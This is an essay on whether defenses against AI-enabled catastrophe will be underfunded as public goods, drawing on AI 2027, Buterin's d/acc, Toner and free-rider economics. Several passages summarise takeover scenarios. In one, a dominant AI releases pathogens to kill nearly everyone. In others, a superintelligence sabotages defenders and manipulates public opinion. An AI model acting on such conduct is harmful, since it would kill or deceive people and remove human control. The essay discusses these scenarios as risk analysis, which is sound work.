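# Will the defenses be paid for? Public goods and AI scenarios that rely on defense keeping up

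## The scenarios in which defense keeps up, and what they assume

Some people who study advanced AI expect it to become cheap and available to almost anyone, including the few who want to kill many people, and still expect the damage to stay limited. They count on defenses spreading along with the AI: sequencing machines that spot unknown pathogens in sewage, filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, programs that find and repair software flaws, and water and power utilities that keep running under attack. Much of the benefit of these defenses goes to people who don't pay for them. Economists usually expect too little of such goods to be bought, because each buyer weighs only their own share of the benefit. A defense that works well in a trial may therefore not be in place when an attack comes.

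### Scenario forecasts and open-weight models

These expectations mostly take the form of scenarios. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story about the future, detailed enough that a reader can point to the step where it goes wrong. The best-known one about AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with colleagues in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The writers said they were highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would loosely resemble reality. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for superhuman AI, not their median guess. This later variant changes some assumptions but keeps the same timeline so that the two stories are easier to compare. Policy institutes write scenarios too.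 For instance, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* gives officials a range of futures to test policies against. Both kinds of scenario are valuable because they are detailed, so it is fair to criticize one for leaving out a step.

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Once it is released, nobody can recall it, and a small team can cheaply remove its safeguards. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controls on who gets capable AI weaken over time, partly for this reason and partly because training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organizations had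 trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

Optimists and pessimists mostly agree up to this point. Dangerous abilities end up in many hands, and they disagree about what happens next.

### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard version of the pessimistic story. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some gray (harmful or mixed), but none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's main example is a nuclear weapon that is easy to make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but he imagines that sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for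 long or confiscated all the glass. Millions of people would have been able to level a city, and some hundreds of them would plausibly have done it, out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some such set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization first leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output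 for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His general remedies are policing that catches nearly every attacker in advance and much stronger global governance. He sketches a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, and estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Much of the optimistic scenario's appeal is that people would be safe without such surveillance.

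Bostrom allows that defense could keep up. On his account, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous method, and it can close again when technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. He would like protective inventions to come before the destructive ones, or as soon afterwards as possible. In a defensive-diffusion scenario this keeps happening, so capable AI spreads widely but harm stays limited because defenses spread as well. In a vulnerable-world scenario, widely available technology lets a few people do catastrophic harm that ordinary defenses cannot stop. Even when a society can afford a defense, no single member may have reason to buy it, and then the vulnerability stays open although a remedy exists.

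### Four versions of the defensive story

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses the slogan "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands it as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He proposes speeding up technology while prioritizing tools that protect people over tools that help them do damage.

Buterin's most detailed case that defense can keep up is *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to the AI Futures Project's scenario. In the ending where humanity dies, an AI that already controls the world releases a dozen quiet-spreading pathogens in major cities in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one side godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they were, even though medicine has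 cured cancer by 2029.

Buterin then multiplies the estimated effects of three measures against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that run in the background and tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they quarantine, might cut it by another factor of 3. A crude general boost to the immune defenses of the airways might contribute a further factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. An outbreak shrinks when the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, is below 1. Clean air alone would lower a reproduction number of 3 to 0.75, and all three measures together would lower it to about 0.17.

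He adds that the combination would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That holds only near the top of his range. Textbooks usually say that each measles case infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and a tenfold reduction from 18 leaves 1.8, so the outbreak still grows. The three factors are round, illustrative figures, not measurements. Multiplying them assumes that each measure works on whatever transmission the others leave and that the equipment is in place nearly everywhere, since the combined factor falls fast with patchy coverage. Of the 18-fold reduction at the top of the range, the immune boost, which people might well buy for their own sake, contributes a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 12 comes from building owners who clean the air for whoever walks in and from infected people who stay home to spare others.

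Buterin acknowledges that readers may find the countermeasures technically feasible but unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, and in many cases he agrees. But he argues that the story he is criticizing is not set in today's world, and that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install lamps.

The argument about software is similar. An attacker with exclusive use of a superhuman bug-finder would do great damage in the short run, but Buterin thinks that in the long run developers will run the same tools on their own code before releasing it and find the bugs first. He admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts.

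He names three preconditions for the collective measures to succeed. Local authorities, not puppets of the dominant AI, must run physical security; that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once; and it must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending. He doesn't list funding, and the third condition, which comes closest, only covers people neglecting their defenses because the AI persuaded them to. They could also do so without being persuaded, because most of the benefit would go to others.

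Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, is worried about terrorists and hackers rather than the hostile AI that concerns Buterin. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would lengthen this buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and somewhat delaying their open release. She proposes using the time to train utility operators, build defensive software on the best models, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring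 and develop medicines that work against many pathogens at once.

The buffer is in effect a deadline, and Toner does not promise that anyone will meet it. The buffer may be too short, the changes may be too hard, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several threats arrive together within a few years, she thinks the odds are poor. Nearly everything on her list also costs money up front. She mentions state and local governments, companies and individuals as people who could act, but does not discuss which of them would have reason to.

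The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy, though their forecast is much calmer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology" whose larger effects will take decades, because people and organizations change their habits slowly. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would put the main defenses downstream, where the attack lands: email filters, browser protections, and screening of purchases that could go into a bioweapon. Their general aim is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm, and they reject attempts to keep capable AI in a few hands.

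Slow diffusion supports this position only in part, because it also delays defenses. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses electrification as an example. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign the whole plant to get them. A hospital or water utility that adopts a new defense faces similar delays, but an attacker with a downloaded model doesn't have to redesign a plant or satisfy a regulator. The essay also comes close to raising the free-rider problem. It says private firms will probably underinvest in AI literacy and open data because these are public goods, and elsewhere it repeats the old complaint that governments spend far too little on pandemic prevention. Together, these remarks suggest that the defenses its own strategy relies on may be underfunded too.

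The version with the most institutional detail comes from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit. Two of its staff members, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, wrote a d/acc scenario after interviewing Buterin and a dozen others. It appeared alongside a second scenario in which AI stays a controllable tool. Both run to 2035, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers them as material for critique and stress-testing, not as predictions.

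This version also covers money in the most detail. Communities install solar panels and batteries that earn an income by storing power and stabilizing the main grid, and that serve as backup when the grid fails. The most successful projects pay for themselves this way. One limit is "resilience inequality", the scenario's term for well-off communities being able to afford several days of backup power while poorer ones stay exposed. Another is that the method depends on having customers in ordinary times, and far fewer would pay for sewer sampling to detect a pathogen that nobody has released yet than for electricity.

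### The argument in premises

For all their differences of mood, the four versions rest on one argument:

1. Capable AI spreads to a great many people, some of them malicious.
2. Defenses exist, or people can develop them, that would keep the harm within bounds if everyone who needed them had them.
3. People put those defenses in place widely enough and in time.
4. So the harm stays bounded.

The falling cost of training supports the first premise, and Buterin's multiplication is an attempt to support the second. The third gets much less argument, and it is the one that underprovision threatens. Underprovision means supplying less of a good than the amount at which the last unit's total benefit to everyone equals its cost.

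Other critics dispute the second premise. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because they think some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to weaponize than to defend against. Defenders would have to succeed in every relevant field, which Barnett and Scher call a very strong requirement. And since threats of retaliation do not restrain suicide terrorists, each weapon needs an actual defense. This last point undercuts Buterin's fallback suggestion that defenses good enough to make an attack partly fail would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. They might deter such an AI, but a person who expects to die in the attack has no such position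 to lose.

This objection differs from underprovision, though the two are easy to confuse because both end in the same disaster. If offense simply wins, a pathogen that gets loose will spread even with lamps in every building and a sampler in every sewer, and no amount of money helps. Money helps a great deal if the pathogen spreads because only a few buildings have lamps, which is the underprovision problem. Trials and transmission models are evidence about whether a fully deployed defense would hold, while budgets, sales and counts of installed equipment are evidence about whether anyone will deploy it.

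Barnett and Scher assert that offense has the advantage more than they demonstrate it. Their document is a research agenda, and one of its open questions is whether defensive acceleration is viable. Buterin's rough arithmetic gives some reason to think that defense against ordinary airborne pathogens is possible. Barnett and Scher's point is stronger where nobody has a good candidate defense, and Buterin himself excludes two threats from his biological argument: mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and mosquito-sized killer drones.

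The third premise can also fail for reasons unrelated to who benefits. Buyers may sensibly wait because nobody has yet shown that the defense works, or they may have signed contracts but face years of installation. A trial would solve the first problem and more electricians would solve the second, but a subsidy may do little for either. Bernardi and colleagues list further obstacles that can keep a known remedy out of use, including poor public understanding, weak institutions for solving collective-action problems, and countries' failure to coordinate. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

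Bostrom's default condition includes the lack of any reliable way to solve global coordination problems. The defensive scenarios leave that lack in place, and part of their appeal is that they need no world government. But getting people to supply a defense that largely benefits others is also a coordination problem. These scenarios therefore still depend on solving coordination problems on a smaller scale, at the level of individual buildings and sewers.

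### Who builds the tools?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, published the day after Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that a rival with trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, if it prepared carefully, and that longer timelines would leave more room for this preparation. He then asked Buterin to write his own version of the AI 2027 scenario, with a page on defensive technologies that people can start work on now, a page on the point where events depart from the original, and one to three pages on what follows, up to about 2035.

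He predicted that Buterin would get stuck in the exercise. After describing personal AI tools that help people resist the dominant AI's persuasion, Buterin would have to explain who built and deployed them, and how. In his view, nobody would have the technical ability to do this before 2028, and by then the dominant AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

Kokotajlo's concern is sabotage by a superintelligence, which a reader who does not expect one can dismiss. But even without a superintelligence, there is still the question of who would install the defenses. If schools in an ordinary country needed ultraviolet lamps in their ceilings, someone would have to put them there. It could be the school district, the state, the parents or the landlord, and each can think of reasons why it should be one of the others.

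He also resisted Buterin's wish to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Given the choice he would prefer armor too, but societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because body armor for everyone would not be feasible. This argument is about cost, which is a slightly different problem from free riding. Body armor protects its wearer, so people have a private incentive to buy it, but they go without because the risk on any given day is small. Defenses against rare catastrophes face the same problem even without free riding.

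In the same discussion, Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought a six-month delay was tolerable because an AI takeover and any broad rollout of physical infrastructure would both take years. That reasoning helps the defender only if the attacker needs infrastructure too, and a group with a few vials of a pathogen does not.

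Kokotajlo's team has since written a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which does not rely on defense alone. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. The main challenge becomes keeping the treaty rather than paying for defenses, and that is hardly easier.

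Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Scher work, made a more general complaint in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, without having read Buterin's essay. He wrote that people who trust defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI should explain where the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. Even a first disaster does not seem to change this. Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, the laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone to invest massively in fast preemptive defenses.

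Two cases are thin evidence, and neither fits underprovision exactly. An AI that talks someone out of a delusion mainly helps that person and the family, who could in principle pay for it. Shutting down a line of research is a prohibition, which may meet political resistance that a purchase would not. Only the last clause of the complaint, about investment, bears on the third premise, and there are at least some cases against it. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against AI that finds software flaws before that ability had spread. They also cite the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, which was partly due to speed limits and safety campaigns as well as to warier pedestrians. Although the British authorities acted after a great many deaths, in both cases a government acted without the people it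 protected first having to raise the money themselves.

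## When a defense is a public good

Governments pay for some protections because the people who benefit would probably not buy enough of them on their own. Economists explain this with the idea of a public good, which is non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Rice is rival, since two people can't eat the same grain. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from using it, as with the light from a streetlight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Paul Samuelson with defining public goods by non-rivalry in 1954 and Richard Musgrave with adding excludability in 1959. National defense has both properties and is the usual textbook example.

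Law and technology can change which goods have these properties. Analog radio reached anyone with a receiver, but digital broadcasters can exclude people who haven't subscribed. A company could likewise sell early warnings of new pathogens only to subscribers, although other people could infer the threat once subscribers responded publicly, such as by closing schools.

Hummel and Lavoie (1994) argue in *National Defense and the Public-Goods Problem* that non-excludability is a more serious obstacle to private provision than non-rivalry. A seller who can turn away non-payers can still charge for a non-rival service, so somebody has a reason to produce it. The main loss is that some people go without a service they could have used at no extra cost. That loss is mild for most services but would be worse for pathogen warnings, because a town that missed the warning would go on infecting the towns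 that paid for it.

### How much is worth building

People buy bread until another loaf is worth no more to them than it costs. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition for the right amount is therefore

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MBᵢ is the benefit that person i gets from one more unit (the marginal benefit) and MC is the cost of that unit (the marginal cost). *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, points out that the same formula covers bread. Your loaf is worth nothing to anyone else, so every term but yours is zero.

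Suppose that 100 towns could share a network of 100 sewage-sampling stations that warns of new pathogens. Each station costs $1 million, so the network costs $100 million. Each town would gain $3 million from it, for a total of $300 million. The towns should build it, since the total gain is three times the cost, but a town that paid for the whole network alone would lose $97 million.

The condition also gives the right number of stations. Say the first station is worth $50,000 to each town, and the value of each further station falls in even steps to $10,000 for the hundredth. These values add up to the $3 million. The hundredth station is then worth $10,000 × 100 = $1 million to the towns together, which is what it costs, so they should stop there. The 110th would be worth only about $600,000. A town that counts only its own benefit wouldn't build even the first station, because it would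 spend $1 million to gain $50,000.

If the towns split the bill evenly, each pays $1 million and comes out $2 million ahead. But each would do even better if the other 99 paid and it paid nothing. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the reasoning that if the supply is inadequate, one person's payment will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person gets it without paying.

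Thirty-four of the towns could pay for the whole network and still come out slightly ahead, because together they would gain $102 million. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about subgroups in general, and adds that the subgroup then has a collective action problem of its own. Every town would rather be among the 66 that pay nothing, and the 34 can't punish the others by switching off the network without hurting themselves.

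A planner who wanted to charge each town according to its benefit would have to know how large that benefit was. Towns that expect to pay more if they report a larger benefit have a reason to understate it. Samuelson considered this difficulty fundamental, and wrote in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* of the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach the best amount of a public good.

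### How much people actually free ride

Real people free ride less than this reasoning implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment. Ten students each receive €10 and decide privately how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A student gets back only 20 cents for each euro contributed, so a purely selfish student gives nothing, even though all ten would double their money if everyone gave everything. Total contributions are usually 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall when the same people play repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face.

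So it is safer to predict that people will contribute too little than that they will contribute nothing. But if a defense works only above some minimum size, even half the ideal contribution could be close to useless. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws a comparison with experiments on climate change in which a group must invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Defenders against AI-assisted attacks are in much the same position, since nobody knows how many clean buildings or patched computers would be enough.

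Mengesha argues that preparation for AI accidents and misuse is a public good. Its benefits spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, restrict a product or keep emergency capacity idle. The argument is mostly theoretical, as the paper does not measure the shortfall in preparation.

### Clubs and private purchases

Many defenses are not pure public goods. Some are club goods, which are non-rival, at least until they get crowded, but whose owners can exclude people. A cinema is the standard example. The filtered air in a members-only gym is another, because one member's breathing doesn't noticeably reduce the air available to the others, and the gym can keep non-members out.

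A respirator is a private good because only one person can wear it at a time and the seller can withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay. It also has an external benefit, meaning a gain to people other than the buyer, because a wearer who avoids infection can't infect anyone else. An air cleaner in a restaurant is between a private and a public good. The diners share the cleaner air, much as club members share facilities, and the owner recovers some of the cost if they value it. The people the diners live with also benefit, but don't pay for it.

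Every public good has external benefits, but many things with external benefits are not public goods. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but honey is still an ordinary product. This matters because a private purchase with an external benefit has at least one motivated buyer. Suppose the restaurant's cleaner costs $1,000 a year and is worth $2,000 to strangers. If it is also worth $600 to the owner, through fewer sick staff and a few extra customers, the owner won't buy it, and society loses a $2,600 benefit that would have cost $1,000. If it is worth $1,200 to the owner, the owner will buy it regardless of the benefit to strangers, although that benefit may still matter for whether the owner buys a second one.

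### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The towns' money went into one budget, so only the total mattered. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that contributions can combine in other ways, and that the severity of free riding depends on how they combine. For a weakest-link good, the least protected member sets the level for everyone, just as the lowest stretch of a sea wall limits the protection of all the land behind it. For a best-shot good, the single largest effort sets the level, so if several teams look for a vaccine and one finds it, the others' work adds little.

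The economist Hal Varian applied this to computer systems. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers two people who depend on the same system. Person i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ, so their expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

P is the probability that the system works, and F is the rule for combining effort. F is x₁ + x₂ for a sum, the smaller of x₁ and x₂ for a weakest link, and the larger for a best shot.

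Under the sum rule, each person wants total effort to rise until vᵢP′ = cᵢ, where P′ is the increase in that probability from one more unit of effort. The person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost wants more effort than the other and ends up supplying all of it. The total is still too low, because the person who supplies it ignores the other's benefit. The gap widens as more people rely on the system. If everyone is identical, the voluntary total stays the same while the best total keeps growing. On this model, a defense that protects a whole country would be much further below the right level than one that protects a village.

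The weakest-link rule leaves much less room for free riding. Anyone who does less than the others lowers everyone's protection, including their own, and any effort beyond what the others make is wasted. People therefore match each other, up to the point where more effort is no longer worth it to them. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder under this rule than under the sum rule, and worst under best shot. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play games with each of the three rules, and the results strongly confirmed this ordering.

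That is encouraging about people's motives, but it doesn't make weakest-link systems safe. Varian shows that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the security of the whole system. If a small clinic gains little from better security and has nobody to install it, the large hospital connected to it is only as secure as the clinic. A range of outcomes is also stable, including one in which nobody makes any effort, because one member's effort achieves nothing if the others make none.

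A weakest-link system with many operators can be likely to fail even when each operator is quite secure. Suppose 100 connected operators fail independently, and each is secure with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them are secure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Raising that to 0.99 would require each operator to be secure with probability 0.9999, which means cutting its chance of failure a hundredfold. The damage depends on whether breaches spread. If an intruder can get from any operator to all the rest, there is a 63 percent chance of losing everything. If breaches don't spread, the system isn't really a weakest-link system, and the expected loss is one operator in a hundred.

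With a best-shot good, one sufficiently motivated person can supply everybody, and a second effort of the same size adds nothing. But each possible supplier may wait for another to act.

### When protection depends on the neighbors

Free riders skip protection because other people's protection already covers them, but people also sometimes skip it because their neighbors are unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study the second problem in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines, whose planes can be blown up by a bag another airline failed to check, and then turning to fire protection and computer security.

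In a hypothetical group of connected utilities, each faces a 10 percent chance per year that an attacker breaks in directly and causes $10 million of damage. Protection stops direct attacks and costs $900,000 a year. If all its neighbors are protected, a utility that buys protection avoids an expected loss of $1 million a year, so protection is worth the price.

Now suppose none of the neighbors is protected, and there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker gets in through one of them whether or not the utility buys protection. Without protection, the utility's chance of suffering the damage is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 percent. With protection it is still 20 percent. Protection now reduces the expected loss by only 8 percent of $10 million, or $800,000. That is less than it costs, so the utility sensibly doesn't buy it. With these figures, protection isn't worth buying once the risk from the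 neighbors passes 10 percent.

Both situations are stable. A utility has no reason to stop paying $900,000 when all the others are protected, and no reason to start when none are, even though it then expects to lose $2.8 million a year. Kunreuther and Heal found that, for identical parties, a wide range of costs and risks leads to these two possible outcomes, where either everyone invests or no one does. In some settings the incentive to invest falls toward zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

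This problem can be cheaper to fix than ordinary free riding. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* gives the example of an apartment house where, once every apartment has sprinklers, nobody has an incentive to remove them. A push to get enough members to buy might therefore only need to be temporary, whereas the towns in the earlier example would be tempted each year to stop paying.

Infectious disease has some of both problems. An office worker gains less from clean air at work if they are likely to catch the disease on the train, so the building's owner has only a weak incentive to clean the air when few other places have done so. But if nearly every other building had clean air, there would be no outbreak, and the owner would gain very little from cleaning one more.

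### The four defenses

Sequencing is the closest to a pure public good. A warning costs almost nothing to share and is hard to keep secret once health officials act on it. One station that catches the pathogen can alert everyone, so sequencing is a best-shot good. More stations still help, because nobody knows beforehand where an outbreak will start. If each station had an independent 5 percent chance of catching the pathogen in time, twenty would give a 64 percent chance of warning.

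Clean indoor air is a club good for the people in a building, and it has an external benefit for everyone else because it reduces transmission. These reductions mostly add up across buildings, so one building with dirty air doesn't cancel the gains from the rest, as it would under a weakest-link rule.

In software, finding a flaw and writing the repair is best shot, since one competent finder is enough and the repair can go to every user at almost no cost. Installing the repair is closer to weakest link, because a patch protects only the systems that have it and an intruder may need just one that doesn't. The fit is inexact because a network that contains breaches well can survive a few unpatched machines. Someone whose home router is attacking strangers has very little reason to patch it if it still runs at full speed.

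Protection for water and power is partly a public good. A utility serves a known group of customers and can add the cost of backup pumps to their bills, so much of the benefit goes to people who pay. Neighboring utilities and hospitals also benefit, because they would have to take up the load if the utility failed. Where operators share a control network or a grid, each one's security can also depend on the others' defenses, a problem known as interdependent security.

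| Defense | What kind of good | How efforts combine | Who has little reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sequencing | Nearly pure public good | Between best shot and sum | Almost everyone acting alone |
| Clean indoor air | Club good with external benefits | Mostly sum | Owners whose visitors carry the benefit away |
| Finding software flaws | Public good if the repair is free | Best shot | Users who expect someone else to look |
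| Installing patches | Private action with external benefits | Nearer weakest link | Owners whose machines mainly harm others |
| Hardened utilities | Club or local public good with external benefits | Separate, or weakest link if connected | Utilities whose failures fall on their neighbors |

Textbooks usually discuss defense at the level of the whole nation, which seems to imply that only a national government can provide it. In *Polycentric Defense*, Coyne and Goodman (2020) ask what changes when economists look at smaller units. A good deal changes for these four defenses, since a school can clean its own air and a city can protect its own pumps, and each keeps some of the benefit. Of the four, sequencing best fits the national model, or an international one.

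### Does offense have the same problem?

Some economists deny that free riding leaves defense too weak. Leeson, Coyne and Duncan (2014), in *A Note on the Market Provision of National Defense*, point out that attacking is also a collective effort. If one nation weakens an enemy, other nations benefit without paying, so the market should also produce too little offense. Since a country needs defense only because of offense, a shortfall in both could leave it adequately defended, depending on which shortfall is larger.

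Joseph Newhard replied that defense must always fare worse, because people contribute less to it when they expect fewer attacks. Leeson, Coyne and Duncan (2016) answer in *Market-Provided National Defense* that self-interest isn't the only reason people contribute. Diners tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and some contributions to defense would likewise continue when the threat was low. But Leeson and colleagues concede that the outlook for efficient defense through the market "is not strong", partly because the two sides need such different numbers of people to cooperate.

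That concession is more damaging when the attacker is one person. Someone who releases a pathogen out of hatred bears the burden and gets the result they wanted. Nobody else has to contribute, so free riding isn't a problem. It is a slight problem for a three-person extortion gang, since each member gets a third of the ransom and might prefer the others to do the work, but three people can keep an eye on each other much more easily than a hundred towns can.

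Varian's simple model of one attacker against one defender makes the asymmetry clearer. The defender pays c per unit of effort and values a working system at v, while the attacker pays d and values its failure at w. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If it is larger, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. The towns together value the warning network at $300 million, but a town deciding alone counts only $3 million, so its c/v is a hundred times higher, while the lone attacker's d/w is unchanged. Free riding can therefore stop the defenders from winning a contest they would otherwise have won, even with the same technology.

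The objection is stronger when the attacker is an insurgency or a terrorist movement that needs thousands of donors and recruits, many of whom would rather let others take the risk. But if capable AI lets one person do work that used to take a team, attackers no longer face this problem, while a defense that needs a hundred town councils to agree still does. Attackers can also benefit from public goods. An open-weight model, for example, is non-rival and non-excludable, and its developer has already paid for it.

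Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), went further and denied that national defense is a public good at all. Armies mostly protect people from other armies, he argued, so "If no one had it, no one would need it." Commenters replied that a single aggressive outlier is enough to create the need. Their reply seems right, and Bostrom worries about the same case. Caplan's argument also depends on defenses that double as weapons, which include armies but not ceiling lamps. The argument is stronger for software, because the same AI can find flaws for a defender or an intruder.

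### When private benefit is enough

A public good doesn't always need shared funding. Suppose one of the hundred towns is a large city that would gain $120 million from the warning network. It would build the network by itself and come out $20 million ahead, and the other 99 would free ride. According to Wikisum's summary, *Olson*, the economist Mancur Olson called groups with a member like this "privileged".

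This seriously limits the argument from underprovision. A company that runs millions of servers may gain enough from finding a flaw in free software to pay for the whole search, and with a best-shot good that would be sufficient for everyone. Private benefit can also come from tying the good to something people already buy, as when ports charged ships for the lighthouses along the coast. But builders choose the amount that suits them. The large city would put stations where they protected its own residents, and would stop adding them once another one was no longer worth $1 million to it alone. Private benefit is also a poor guarantee for weakest-link goods, since the most interested member can't make up for the least interested one except by paying for their protection as well.

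The benefit to outsiders from a defense matters here only if their share is large enough, and the buyer's share small enough, to change what gets built.

### Unpaid for, unproven or slow

A defense may be missing for other reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

A defense is unpaid for if it works, someone could supply it, and its total benefit exceeds its cost, but no single buyer would benefit enough to cover the price. The best evidence would be buyers who decline the defense at full price but accept it once someone else covers part of the price. Low sales alone don't show this, because the defense may not be worth its cost. If a $100 million defense would benefit a hundred towns by only $800,000 each, the total benefit would be $80 million, and the towns would be right not to buy it.

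A defense is unproven if nobody has shown how large its benefit is, so even a buyer who kept all of that benefit would hesitate. It is merely slow if buyers have committed the money and are still waiting for the defense, which signed contracts and order backlogs would show.

These can be hard to separate because one may cause another. A trial's published result is a public good because every manufacturer and building owner can use it, including those who didn't help fund the trial. A defense may therefore stay unproven for years because nobody will pay for the proof. Delays can also occur because no factory was willing to keep spare capacity for an emergency that might never come. In such cases it helps to ask the same question about the trial or the factory. The people who could have produced the evidence may face a free-rider problem even though a building owner who is waiting for it does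 not.

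## Why governments may underfund protection

The standard remedy for free riding is taxation. If a government taxes all hundred towns $1 million each, no town can leave the others to pay, and the government can afford the warning network.

This shows only that a government could supply the right amount of protection, not that it would want to. In an Econlib article on national defense, Benjamin Zycher explains why a democratic majority may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. The majority can tax everybody and spend the proceeds on things that mainly benefit its own members, such as farm subsidies, whereas a shared defense helps the minority just as much. Majority rule can therefore also lead to too little protection.

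### Do voters reward preparation?

Politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to fund protection if it wins votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether it does, using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal disaster programs into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Then they estimated, across about 3,100 counties,

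vote = county + year + β₁ · damage + β₂ · relief + β₃ · preparedness + β₄ · previous vote.

"Vote" is the share of votes that went to the president's party. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election, and each is measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county and year terms control for a county's lasting political leanings and any national swing, so the estimates come from changes in spending within the same county.

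In the fuller model, β₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points. Each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 of relief. β₃ was −0.136 and was not distinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage in one four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime, after allowing for interest and depreciation. The next project would probably return less than this average, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first, but the return could fall a long way before the spending stopped being worthwhile. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

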